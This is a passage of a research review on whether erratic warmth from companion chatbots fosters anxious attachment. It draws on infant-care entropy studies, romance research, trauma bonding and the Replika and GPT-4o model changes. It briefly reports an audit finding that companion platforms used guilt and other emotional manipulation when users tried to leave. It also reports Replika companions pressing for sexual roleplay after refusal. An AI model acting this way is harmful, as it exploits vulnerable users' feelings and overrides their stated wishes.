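Here $i$ is the mother's current combination of signals and $j$ is the next one. The probability that $j$ follows $i$ is $p(j \mid i)$, and $\pi(i)$ is the share of all steps in the sequence that start from $i$. Surprise, measured in bits, is $-\log_2 p(j \mid i)$, so an event with probability one half carries 1 bit and one with probability one eighth carries 3. The inner sum is the average surprise at what follows $i$, and the outer sum averages this over all combinations, weighted by how often each occurs.

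An example with three hypothetical mothers shows how it works. Each mother does only three things: speak, touch the baby and show a toy. She does them one at a time and equally often.

| Mother | After speaking | After touching | After showing a toy | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine | Always touches | Always shows a toy | Always speaks | 0 bits |
| Loose routine | Touches 90%, toy 10% | Toy 90%, speaks 10% | Speaks 90%, touches 10% | 0.47 bits |
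| No routine | Touches 50%, toy 50% | Toy 50%, speaks 50% | Speaks 50%, touches 50% | 1 bit |

With eight combinations, the highest possible value is $\log_2 7$, or 2.807 bits, because a transition always leads to one of the seven other combinations.

The same formula can be applied to the macaques' food. Within the long run of fortnights, an observer who knows only whether food was easy or hard yesterday can expect the same today about 13 times out of 14, which gives roughly 0.37 bits a day. Tossing a coin every morning to decide where to put the food would give 1 bit. That would have been a closer model of an erratic caregiver, but no one seems to have tried it.

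### Unpredictable is not the same as insensitive

In *The Connection and Development of Unpredictability and Sensitivity in Maternal Care*, Holmberg, Kataja and colleagues (2022) used the measure on Finnish families. They scored ten minutes of free play for 356 mothers and their 30-month-old children, and had also filmed 103 of these pairs when the child was 8 months old. Separate coders rated the mothers from 1 to 7 on sensitivity, the quality Ainsworth had scored in Baltimore.

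Among the 103 mothers, the average entropy rate was 0.87 bits at 8 months and 0.79 at 30 months. A coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, so a typical mother's next move at 8 months was a little easier to guess than a coin toss. Average sensitivity hardly changed between the two ages. Mothers who were relatively unpredictable with their babies tended to be relatively unpredictable with their toddlers, but the correlation was only .30. The correlation for sensitivity was about the same.

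More unpredictable mothers were slightly less sensitive. The correlation was −.28 at 8 months and −.15 at 30 months, so the two qualities shared about 8% and 2% of their variance. An observer who knew how sensitive a mother was could therefore infer very little about how predictable she was.

Weak correlations can also come from poor measurement, and ten minutes of play is a brief sample of a mother's behaviour. Suppose, pessimistically, that only half the variance in each score reflected a lasting quality of the mother and the rest was noise. The corrected correlations would then be −.56 and −.29, and the two qualities would share at most 31% of their variance, so they would still clearly be different things.

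Sensitivity and unpredictability also had different links to the mother's mood. Mothers with high depressive symptoms from pregnancy onwards averaged 4.66 for sensitivity at 30 months, compared with 5.30 for the others, but were no more unpredictable. Earlier studies had found more unpredictability in mothers who were depressed or anxious at the time, so the link between mood and unpredictability isn't settled.

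This result partly answers the main objection to the Baltimore study, which is that its erratic mothers were also the unresponsive ones. Researchers who measure both sensitivity and predictability in a few hundred families can find plenty of mothers who have one without the other. They could then compare attachment in the two groups' children.

### What happens to the children

That comparison is still missing. Holmberg and colleagues did not measure attachment, and the child outcomes they list from earlier human studies are poorer cognitive development, poorer self-control and a blunted cortisol stress response. In one of those studies, unpredictability helped predict children's cognitive development even after the researchers controlled for mothers' sensitivity. Holmberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which rat mothers with too little nesting material gave fragmented care. Their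 pups later had impaired memory and took less pleasure in things, but the scarcity could have contributed to these effects as well as the erratic care.

Amso, Bottino and colleagues (2026), in *Microbiome-behavior coupling shapes infant adaptation to early maternal unpredictability*, followed 255 infants from Gugulethu, South Africa. They filmed each mother playing with her baby at two to six months old, and scored about five minutes of play without toys. Their entropy formula is equivalent to the Finnish one, but the values can't be compared because they tracked five behaviours in any combination, which allows up to 32 states.

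When the children were 19 to 28 months old, an experimenter showed each child a wand with glitter and lights, put it within reach and asked them not to touch it. Each child's score was how long they waited, up to 30 seconds. Children of more unpredictable mothers tended to show less self-control.

Some babies who kept shifting their gaze to and from their unpredictable mothers were an exception, later doing about as well on the wand task as babies with predictable mothers. The companion-bot hypothesis treats close monitoring as an early step toward anxious attachment, but here it went with a better outcome. Waiting for a toy is different from trusting that someone will come, so a child could do well on the task and still be anxious about his mother. No one tested that. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat frequent checking as a sign of harm in itself.

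The entropy rate is also a limited measure of inconsistent care because it reflects how predictable the mother's next signal is from her last one, regardless of what the baby wanted. A mother who speaks, touches and shows a toy in strict rotation while her baby screams would score zero, the most predictable score possible, while one who follows her baby's changing moods could score high because the baby is hard to predict. The Finnish measure includes only one thing about the baby, whether he is looking at what his mother shows him.

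Existing studies show that the moment-to-moment pattern of care is associated with how children develop, but the pattern they measure isn't quite contingency. To capture contingency, researchers would have to condition the mother's response on the baby's signal as well as on her own last move. Anyone applying entropy to a companion bot would likewise have to condition the bot's response on the user's signal as well as on the bot's own last move.

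### When closer coordination is worse

Joseph Jaffe, Beatrice Beebe and colleagues timed the sounds and pauses between four-month-old babies and their mothers. In their 2001 monograph, moderate coordination between mother and baby best predicted secure attachment at one year. *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels* (Müller, Zietlow and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar finding, in which both low and high contingency predicted insecurity.

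Jaffe and Beebe interpreted very tight coordination as vigilance, with mother and baby tracking each other closely because something about the interaction was uncertain or difficult. If so, the finding doesn't show that reliable responses are harmful, but it is evidence against the idea that a caregiver should aim for a perfect match at every moment.

The psychologist Edward Tronick, a co-author of the Müller paper, has a different explanation. In his model, mother and baby are constantly mismatched because she misreads him or he can't make himself clear. Each mismatch causes a little stress, which ends when one of them adjusts to the other. Tronick calls this adjustment repair. Babies learn to manage distress by going through this cycle many times, so a baby whose caregiver never made mistakes would get no practice. He would also stay distressed if the mismatches were never repaired.

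Müller and colleagues tested whether quick repair predicts secure attachment. Each mother played with her baby for two minutes, then deliberately kept her face blank and did not respond for two minutes, then played again. The researchers timed how long mother and baby took, once play resumed, to share a positive or attentive state. They tested 58 pairs when the babies were 3 to 8 months old, and assessed attachment when the children were between one and two years old. In 22 of the pairs, the mother had an anxiety disorder.

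Repair took 8.9 seconds on average, though some pairs needed well over a minute and nine never did it. Each extra second raised the odds of insecure attachment by 4.2%, so a ten-second delay raised them by about half, but the confidence interval for the per-second effect is wide (0.5% to 11%). An anxiety disorder in the mother had a much larger association, with more than five times the odds.

Only one of the 58 babies showed resistant attachment, the pattern that inconsistent care is supposed to produce. Of the other insecure babies, 13 were avoidant and 7 were disorganised, with no coherent strategy in their behaviour towards the mother. The study therefore supports a link between slow repair and insecurity in general, but provides almost no evidence about anxious attachment in particular. If the link carried over to companion bots, how quickly a bot recovered from a cold reply could matter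 more than whether it ever gave one.

Monkeys also seem to benefit from some disruption. According to *Cognitive reserve and adaptive resilience*, a 2026 review, researchers briefly and repeatedly separated young squirrel monkeys from their mothers. These monkeys later reacted less strongly to new stresses than monkeys without the separations. *Nonlinear relationship between early life stress exposure and subsequent resilience in monkeys* reports that young monkeys with one or two early stressors clung less to their mothers and explored more than monkeys with none or several.

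These infants, whose mothers were intermittently absent, ended up less clingy, while those in the variable foraging groups ended up clingier. This is plausibly because each separation was short and ended in a reunion, whereas a mother could be distracted for days during a fortnight when foraging was hard. But the experiments also differed in species, the infants' ages and how stressed the mothers were, and none of them compared regular separations with random ones. They can't show whether the prompt recovery or the small dose of stress made the difference.

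## Adults who are unsure of a partner's affection

Most companion bot users are adults or teenagers, who, unlike infants and monkeys, can tell a researcher what worries them about a relationship. Psychologists who study couples can therefore measure anxiety about a particular partner separately from general attachment style. This anxiety is the human counterpart of bot-specific anxiety, so the research measures something close to the outcome in question. It provides weaker evidence about the cause, inconsistent responsiveness, because most of the studies recorded how people felt about a partner rather than how the partner behaved.

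### Not knowing whether someone wants you

Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *The Attachment System in Fledgling Relationships*, asked American students how much they agreed with statements such as "I need a lot of reassurance that ____ cares about me". Students in a relationship answered about their partner, and single students about the person they most wanted to date. In three samples, of 371, 55 and 60 students, the single students were more anxious than those in a relationship, by between a third and a half of a standard deviation. The difference in the sample of 55 fell just short of statistical significance.

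People may simply long for those who are out of reach. To test this, researchers ran speed-dating evenings for 163 undergraduates and sent them a short questionnaire every three days for a month. Only 12 students reported on the same match both as a prospect and as someone they were dating, so the researchers added 11 who had done so with someone from outside the event. On a seven-point scale, these 23 people's anxiety averaged 4.03 while the other person was a prospect and 3.48 while they were dating.

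Students were also 3.7 times as likely to send the first message for each extra standard deviation of anxiety about a match. The matches agreed that anxious students initiated more, and they enjoyed the contact just as much. Eastwick and Finkel conclude that anxiety early in a romance is normal and even useful, because it prompts people to seek closeness. A new user who worries about a companion bot is therefore not necessarily being harmed.

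These results are weak evidence about inconsistent warmth. Nobody recorded how the prospective partners behaved, so the stage of the relationship was used as a proxy for uncertainty. In the speed-dating study, one of the three anxiety items was about whether students felt uncertain about the other person's feelings, so part of the link between uncertainty and anxiety comes from the questionnaire itself.

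The researchers also ran an experiment with 39 single students. Some wrote for four minutes about a time when the person they wanted had been reluctant to get close, and the others described that person's typical day. The first group reported more passion and stronger attachment but did not score significantly higher on anxiety (3.94 against 3.49). Remembering reluctance seems to have increased longing, possibly without increasing anxiety. Reluctance also differs from inconsistency, since a person can be consistently reluctant.

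Uncertainty can even be pleasant. Whitchurch, Wilson and Gilbert (2010), in *He Loves Me, He Loves Me Not*, told 47 women at the University of Virginia that male students elsewhere had seen their Facebook profiles and rated how well they would get along. Each woman then looked at four of the men's profiles, which the researchers had invented. The researchers told some women that these men had liked them best, others that the men had given them average ratings, and the rest that it could be either.

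| What the women believed | Attraction to the men (standardised) | Thoughts about the men (1–9) | Mood (1–21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The men liked them best | 0.12 | 3.56 | 16.1 |
| The men liked them an average amount | −0.62 | 4.63 | 13.6 |
| It could be either | 0.57 | 5.07 | 16.6 |

The women who didn't know how much the men liked them were the most attracted, and their mood was no worse than that of the women who were sure the men liked them. The researchers suggest that the uncertain women kept thinking about the men and took this as a sign that they were attracted to them. Their test of this explanation was inconclusive. The women in the average group thought about the men nearly as often as the uncertain women did, yet liked them least, so frequent thoughts probably increase liking only when there is something good to think about.

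The worst these women could learn was that four strangers found them average. Whitchurch and colleagues point out that uncertainty usually makes people feel worse when one of the possible outcomes is bad, as with biopsy results. The man whose father is in hospital is closer to the biopsy patient, because he already relies on the comfort he may not get. The men's warmth also stayed constant in this experiment, and the women just didn't know how much the men liked them.

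### When commitment seems to come and go

A partner whose commitment appears to rise and fall is more like an erratic bot. In 2006, Ximena Arriaga and her colleagues published research on whether such fluctuations put dating couples' relationships at risk. *The Ebbs and Flows of Attachment* (Girme, Agnew and colleagues, 2017), which reviews this and related work, reports that people whose view of their partner's commitment fluctuated more were more likely to break up.

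Inconsistency may drive people away as well as make them cling. A survey of an inconsistent bot's current users would miss everyone who had already left, and could make clinging look like the usual response.

The link between fluctuating commitment and instability may also depend on a couple's history. *Fluctuation in on‐again/off‐again romantic relationships* is based on weekly surveys over eight weeks. Larger swings in perceived commitment were associated with less stability in relationships without a history of breaking up and reuniting, but on-off couples did not show the same pattern. Users who have seen a companion change and recover several times might likewise be less troubled by a week when it seems cold, though nobody has tested this.

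Girme and colleagues then studied fluctuations in attachment itself. In one sample, researchers interviewed 324 people in Los Angeles up to four times over a year about their main sexual partner. In the other, 171 couples expecting a first child filled in questionnaires six weeks before the birth and every six months afterwards for two years. For each person, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of anxiety about the partner across these occasions, then examined how relationship satisfaction changed. The table converts the slopes from their model into approximate totals, taking "low" and "high" as one standard deviation below and above the mean.

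| Anxiety at the start | Fluctuation in anxiety | Change in satisfaction over one year, individuals (scale 0–8) | Change in satisfaction over two years, couples (scale 0–50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Low | High | −1.2 | −5.8 |
| High | Low | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| High | High | −0.2 | −2.4 |

Fluctuations were linked to the largest fall in satisfaction among people who began with little anxiety. Girme and colleagues think this is because secure people expect stability. In a separate survey of 409 adults, those with less anxiety about their partner did expect a steadier relationship. None of the studies tested whether broken expectations caused the fall in satisfaction. If they did, an erratic bot might disappoint a secure user more than an anxious one who never trusted it.

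The scale could also explain the results. In the Los Angeles sample, one standard deviation below the mean was 0.99, and the lowest possible score was 1. Someone who starts at the bottom can only fluctuate upwards. Suppose one person scores 1, 1, 1, 1 over the year and another scores 1, 3, 3, 1. The second person fluctuates more but is also more anxious on average (2 against 1). The researchers controlled for steady rises or falls in anxiety, but this example has neither. As with Ainsworth's sensitivity scale, the average and the variability change together, and either could explain the loss of satisfaction.

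The researchers also measured satisfaction over the same months as the fluctuations in attachment, so a failing relationship could have unsettled people's attachment rather than the other way round.

Girme and colleagues came closer to measuring inconsistent treatment in another analysis of the couples. They asked both partners how often each was cold, rude or angry to the other, and found that satisfaction fell faster in couples where this behaviour varied more. Average scores for bad behaviour were again near the bottom of the scale, so couples with more variation probably also had more bad behaviour. The outcome was satisfaction rather than anxiety, and a person can be dissatisfied with a partner without worrying about losing them.

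### Anxious people notice more coldness

Another objection to nearly all of this research is that it depends on what people say about their own relationships. Eastwick and Finkel cite earlier studies in which anxious people saw their partners as inattentive, interpreted their partners' actions negatively, and perceived more conflict than there was. The hypothesis is that an inconsistent partner causes anxiety, but these findings suggest that anxiety could make a partner seem inconsistent.

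Studies that question people repeatedly during ordinary days support the objection. In *Everyday State Attachment*, which used two samples of adults, people who were generally low in attachment anxiety and avoidance felt more secure from moment to moment, and their sense of security varied less. General attachment style did not predict how much a feeling carried over from one moment to the next. Insecure people's sense of security therefore varied more, but it did not seem to stay low once it dropped.

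This is a serious objection to surveys, but it doesn't fully explain their results. In the Los Angeles sample, people's anxiety at the start had almost no relation to how much it later fluctuated, and among the expectant couples the relation was slight. Causation could also run both ways, since someone who is quick to see coldness will see more of it in a partner who really is cold at times.

Anxious people tend to use chatbots more, which makes the problem worse for companion bots, but transcripts make it easier to solve. Couples rarely have such a record of their conversations. A rater who knows nothing about the user can score the warmth of each of the bot's replies, and researchers can compare those scores with the user's impression. Randomly assigning people to a steady or an erratic bot would be better still, since both groups would then contain about the same number of anxious people.

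### Why people keep trying

Intermittent reinforcement could keep someone returning to an erratic bot whether or not they are anxious about it. When a reward stops for good, the behaviour that earned it gradually dies out, a process called extinction. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that extinction is usually quick if the reward came every time and much slower if it came unpredictably.

Part of the reason is that it is hard to tell when unpredictable rewards have ended. If a bot has always been warm when its user is sad, one cold reply is enough to show that something has changed. But if each reply is warm or cold as if by the toss of a coin, the probability of five cold replies in a row is $0.5^5 = 1/32$, or about 3%. A run of five will still turn up on average once every 62 replies. A regular user has probably been through one before and seen the warmth return, so trying again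 is reasonable.

The same reasoning can say how long a sensible user would go on. Before the cold replies begin, let the user think there is a 5% chance that the warmth has stopped for good. If a fraction $c$ of the bot's replies were cold anyway, then after $n$ cold replies in a row, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it has stopped:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^n.$$

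Once the odds pass 1, the user should think that the warmth has probably ended.

| Share of replies that used to be warm | Variance | Cold replies in a row before the odds pass 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 14 |

In this model, how long a user has reason to persist depends on how rare the bot's warmth was rather than how much it varied. A bot that is warm 20% of the time has the same variance as one that is warm 80% of the time, but its user has reason to persist seven times as long. Many real users, however, would not find a bot that was cold 80% of the time worth talking to and would never form a habit around it.

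Difficulty detecting a change is probably only part of why people persist after rewards stop. The psychologist Abram Amsel proposed that learners who get unpredictable rewards also learn to keep going when they feel frustrated, because persisting has often led to a reward. A user whose bot was unpredictably warm might write to it again even after concluding that the update had made it permanently cold.

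None of this proves anxiety. The calculation in the table involves no emotion, and people redial a busy number many times without fearing that the other person has stopped caring about them. A study that counted how often users retried after a cold reply would measure persistence. To find anxious attachment, researchers would have to ask users whether they worried about the bot between conversations and whether they took its coldness as a sign that it was withdrawing from them. Persistence can still be a problem, and it could justify a law against variable rewards such as Oregon's without any evidence of anxiety.

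### Attachment to abusive partners

According to the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter's theory of traumatic bonding, intermittent abuse creates strong emotional attachment to the abuser. *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993) describes their test of the theory. They interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners and assessed them again six months later. Fifty of the partners had been physically violent.

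The women tended to feel more attached to their former partners if the intermittent maltreatment had been more extreme and the power difference greater. These factors also predicted trauma symptoms and self-esteem at both interviews. The women's attachment, symptoms and self-esteem correlated with one another each time.

A link that lasts for six months after a separation deserves attention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inconsistency. "Extreme" intermittent maltreatment is both irregular and severe, and the research on infants has the same problem. All the women in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* had left their partners, and women who stay may differ from them. Strong attachment is also not the same as anxious attachment, although women who long for a partner who hurt them could well have both. According to *Traumatic Bonding*, an encyclopedia entry, nobody has studied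 this longing rigorously enough to reach definite conclusions.

The University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build 'trauma bonds' with victims* describes more recent interviews with women whose partners began with overwhelming affection and then changed without warning. One woman recalled, "I spent hours thinking if I did something to make him switch." The Columbia Gorge News quotes the researcher, Dr. Lesiak, as saying that the men's behaviour fits a pattern of intermittent reward and punishment. If the companion-bot hypothesis is correct, users should also spend hours looking for the cause of a bot's changed behaviour after an unexplained update. But every woman in the study also reported childhood trauma, and the men used what they learned about it to control them, so the sudden changes were only one of several possible reasons for the women's attachment.

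Findings about abusive relationships may not apply to chatbots, because abuse involves fear and power. An abusive partner can injure a woman and is often also the person who comforts her afterwards, whereas a user who gets a cold reply is in no physical danger and can close the app. As *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* explains, Dutton and Painter's theory makes a marked imbalance of power one of two conditions for the bond, so it doesn't predict that intermittent kindness alone would be enough. The review also notes that no theory of these attachments is widely accepted.

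A company has some power over the users of its companion app, since it can change or delete a companion without their say. But users risk loss rather than injury, and the company doesn't normally use this power to punish them. The research on abuse is therefore poor evidence about a bot that is warm on some days and cool on others. It would be more relevant to a bot that insulted or threatened its user and then made up with them.

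### How far an adult's attachment style changes

An adult's general attachment style can change, but not easily. Girme and colleagues cite studies in which 65 to 80% of adults fell into the same attachment category when researchers asked them again between a week and four years later. Some of the apparent change must be measurement error, because few people's expectations of others change much within a week. Over a lifetime, at least 40% of people change category, often after a major event such as starting or ending an important relationship.

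A partner's behavior can contribute to changes in a person's general attachment style. In work that Girme and colleagues review, people whose partners gave them too little support under stress became more anxious and more avoidant in general, while those with supportive partners became less avoidant. This is the best evidence here that one relationship can alter a person's general style. However, it concerns poor support rather than inconsistent support, and the partners were central to these people's lives, which a companion bot may not be.

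A change in attachment that follows an event may also fade. Simply Psychology's *Do Life Events Lead to Enduring Changes in Adult Attachment Styles?* explains that most earlier researchers had compared people who had been through an event with people who hadn't, which can't distinguish a temporary change from a permanent one. In 2021, Chris Fraley, Omri Gillath and Pascal Deboeck published a study that followed the same people over time. Some people changed more than others, and whether the change lasted was related to how they interpreted the event. By analogy, a user who attributes a cold reply to a software update might recover sooner than one who takes it as a rejection.

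*Temporal Dynamics Between State Attachment Security, Avoidance, and Anxiety* (Tammilehto, Kaurin and colleagues, 2025) reported on two groups of people who answered questions about their attachment feelings during daily life. Changes in their general sense of security influenced what they felt next more than changes in anxiety or avoidance did. If feelings about companion bots follow a similar pattern, a study that asked only about worry could miss an earlier loss of security.

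These everyday fluctuations make lasting change hard to detect. In Girme's Los Angeles sample, average anxiety about the partner stayed between 2.3 and 2.5 on a seven-point scale all year, but a typical person's score varied between interviews with a standard deviation of 0.7. If a companion-bot user's anxiety rose by half a point after a week of cold replies, that would be well within this normal variation. To show that a bot had changed someone's attachment style, researchers would need to measure anxiety several times before the bot became erratic and again several times months afterwards, and to ask about friends, family and partners as well as the bot.

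## Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025, when companies changed the companion

Companies abruptly changed Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025, when many people were attached to them, then gave some users the old version back. Users wrote publicly about both events as they happened, so researchers can compare posts from before and after each change. The posts are good evidence of grief but much weaker evidence of anxious attachment, partly because of which weeks the researchers chose to study.

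### Replika, February and March 2023

Replika users could pay $69.99 a year to make the companion a romantic partner. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, a Reuters story published by Prothom Alo, reports that 250,000 of the app's 2 million users had paid subscriptions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an order against the app on 2 February 2023. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, cites press reports of tests on the chatbot. At about the same time, Replika's companions stopped taking part in erotic roleplay worldwide. They answered users who suggested it with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, denied that the Italian order was the reason.

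Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and considered himself married to it. He told Reuters that it had become "a shell of her former self". In the weeks after the change, he sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before it turned cold again, which he attributed to further code updates.

On Friday 24 March, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the old version. Tong, in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, quotes Kuyda's promise to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were". Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three the next morning. He was delighted, but began to worry that the developers would now forget Lily Rose as an obsolete model.

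The app's behaviour had shifted before. Motherboard reports that in 2021 some users complained of the opposite problem, companions that pressed for sexual roleplay after the user had said no.

### ChatGPT, August 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, in a post with 10,000 upvotes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Sunday 10 August that the model would return. It was back by Tuesday 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

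OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised them "plenty of notice" before any future removal. It also mentions a fault in GPT-5's first week that sent some prompts to the wrong model, so some of the uneven replies people complained about were probably accidental.

A less visible change followed in September, when OpenAI began testing a system that sends sensitive or emotional messages to a different model, regardless of which model the user has picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system "may switch mid-chat" and decides separately for each message (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder points out that users would learn of a switch only by asking which model was active. Subscribers complained that they couldn't turn the system off, according to TechRadar's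 *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

OpenAI's statement confirms that ChatGPT switched models within conversations, but the evidence that its tone changed when it switched is weaker. Wu assigned 4,540 posts to a theme covering routing, safety mechanisms and similar adjustments, and these posts often described the model as more rigid afterwards. These are users' impressions, though, and someone who suspects a switch may well read a neutral reply as cold. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* did not compare the replies themselves.

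Even the broader complaint that GPT-4o's successors were colder is disputed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) clinically assessed several GPT generations and concluded that empathy had not changed. A user could still find it jarring if the style of the replies changes mid-conversation, even if both models would score equally well on empathy.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It reported that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That share is low partly because users on the free plan did not regain access when the model returned in August 2025. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept the model in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

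### How much grief the changes caused

Julian De Freitas, who proposed that updates may induce anxious attachment, studied both events with colleagues in *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). They classified 54,861 posts from the Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit, recording whether each was positive or negative, its main emotion, and any explicit mention of loss or mental health (Boles, *Chatbot attachment issues*, 2026).

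| Forum | Negative posts, 30 days before | Negative posts, 30 days after | Odds of a negative post multiplied by | Posts about losing the companion that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | 4.1 | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | 2.0 | About 15% |

Loss-related sadness and anger rose on both forums, and users described the chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". Users who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to express poor mental health and to long for the old version. The mental health figures are counts of terms such as "depressed" and "can't cope", not diagnoses.

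The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum, which fits the app's focus on intimacy. But the timing of the restorations may explain some of the difference. Replika's came about seven weeks after the change, outside the 30-day "after" period. ChatGPT's paying users had GPT-4o back within five days, so they had it for most of that period. The difference may also reflect the many people on the ChatGPT forum who use it only for work.

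These are percentages of posts, not people. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users select themselves and are probably heavier users than most, and predicts a milder reaction in the average person. A crisis also changes who posts. If the Replika forum had 100 posts in the month before the update, 13 of them negative, and upset newcomers then added 40 negative posts while everyone else posted as before, 53 of 140 posts would be negative, or 38%. In principle, the whole rise could have happened without any earlier poster feeling worse. Tracking the same accounts before and after the update would show how much of the rise came from a change in who was posting.

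The team's surveys avoid that problem. In them, active Replika users said how disappointed they would be, and how much they would mourn, if they lost their companion. They answered the same questions about a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car, and about a pet. According to De Freitas, users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the other things. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology, but less than a pet.

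That contrast is the most persuasive part of the study, because people who simply loved their gadgets should have expected more of both. But people often overestimate how badly a loss will hurt them, and a survey of active users leaves out everyone who grieved in 2023 and quit.

The paper also includes controlled experiments. De Freitas concludes from all three kinds of evidence that an update causes separation distress, not just disappointment, when it disrupts what users see as the AI's identity. On this account, a faster or more capable model would upset few people if it still seemed like the same companion.

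### Telling loss from anxiety

Grief after one lasting change is a response to loss. A securely attached person whose partner dies is sad and angry, and longs for the partner. *Mourning the loss of AI companions* found all of these reactions in the posts, but users could have had them without ever doubting how the companion behaved before the change.

Anxious attachment involves worry about what might happen next. An anxious user would keep checking whether the bot had changed, test it with questions only the old version would answer well, ask whether it still cared, and dread the next update. These signs are hard to observe after a lasting removal, because the user has nothing left to check. They should be easier to see if the old version returns, which should relieve a user who was only grieving but leave an anxious user worried about losing it again. Ainsworth also learned more from infants'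 reunions with their caregivers than from their separations.

Several analyses of the ChatGPT case stop too early for that. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025, ending two days after GPT-4o came back. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work. Most of the rest fitted none of Lai's ten categories. One user regretted having had no chance to say goodbye. Another, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

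*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost bond and asked for the option to use the earlier model. In reactions like these, users grieve and ask for the old model back. *"Death" of a Chatbot* says that such endings give users no closure. A replaced model may be especially hard to mourn because the app still opens and a different model answers.

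A good deal of the protest also had little to do with attachment. Lai found that 27.7% of posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts mentioning a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal. So some users were angry that the company had made a decision for them, as they might be about a forced redesign of their email. The volume of protest is therefore a bad measure of how attached people were.

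Wu's collection is better suited because it runs from August 2025 to March 2026, which includes the five and a half months between GPT-4o's return and the announcement of its retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the collection's 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Discussion continued after GPT-4o returned and surged several times when OpenAI made further changes. The largest theme, at 15% of the posts clear enough to classify, was how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it.

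That looks a little like fear of the next change. But Wu did not try to infer what users felt, and distrusting a company is different from doubting a companion. A soldier's son may be sure of his father's love and still dread the next posting. His worry about his father's availability is part of anxious attachment, but he has no reason to ask whether his father still loves him. A ChatGPT user who blames only OpenAI may likewise fear losing the bot without doubting its affection, while one who thinks the bot has lost interest is closer to the anxious lover.

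The same posts offer some evidence on whether users missed a companion or just an activity that another chatbot could supply. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, and 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o argued that nothing else was equivalent. This favours separation distress over withdrawal from a habit, at least among the people posting. However, Wu collected only posts with the hashtag #keep4o, and people happy with a substitute had little reason to use it.

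### What users said to the bots themselves

Reassurance-seeking is easier to study in private conversations than in a protest campaign. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers excluded histories that were purely fictional roleplay. Three to five annotators checked each remaining history for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance and, separately, for signs of harm.

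At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, and harm appeared in 10.5%. Most of the behaviours were mild, such as treating the bot as a friend or telling it about one's private life. The code closest to anxious attachment covers fear, grief or panic about losing the AI or significant changes in it. Annotators applied it 27 times, but in only two histories. They recorded one instance of compulsive return, in which someone keeps coming back despite trying to stop.

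Most of the remarks that sound like anxious attachment came from one participant, P1, who had a romantic relationship with a companion called Alaric. P1 wrote, "I don't know what changed between us". (The researchers lightly paraphrased all quotations to protect privacy.) P1 also told Alaric that it seemed less invested in the relationship than before, might not care whether P1 came back, and had stopped sending gifts and poems.

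P1's experience with Alaric would be a striking case for the hypothesis if the cause were known, but Nguyen and colleagues identify no update or other cause. The bot may have changed, or P1 may have been quick to see coldness in ordinary variation. Scoring the warmth of Alaric's replies before and after P1 began to complain would help to distinguish these explanations.

P1 also felt guilty about not making more time for Alaric. De Freitas would probably class this guilt separately from attachment, as part of the caregiving system, which motivates people to protect someone who seems to need them. An audit he cites found that all five companion platforms it examined used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, when users tried to leave. People can also worry about someone in their care, as parents do, without being anxiously attached to them. Butterworth's worry that the developers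 would forget Lily Rose may be partly of this kind, since he said it was "ultimately about her".

Another participant, P6, told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked his name. He was furious and said he felt it wasn't listening. The bot later gave him more practical advice. Attachment researchers would worry most about a failure to respond to acute distress, but a single failure followed by an angry demand and a better answer also happens in plenty of secure relationships.

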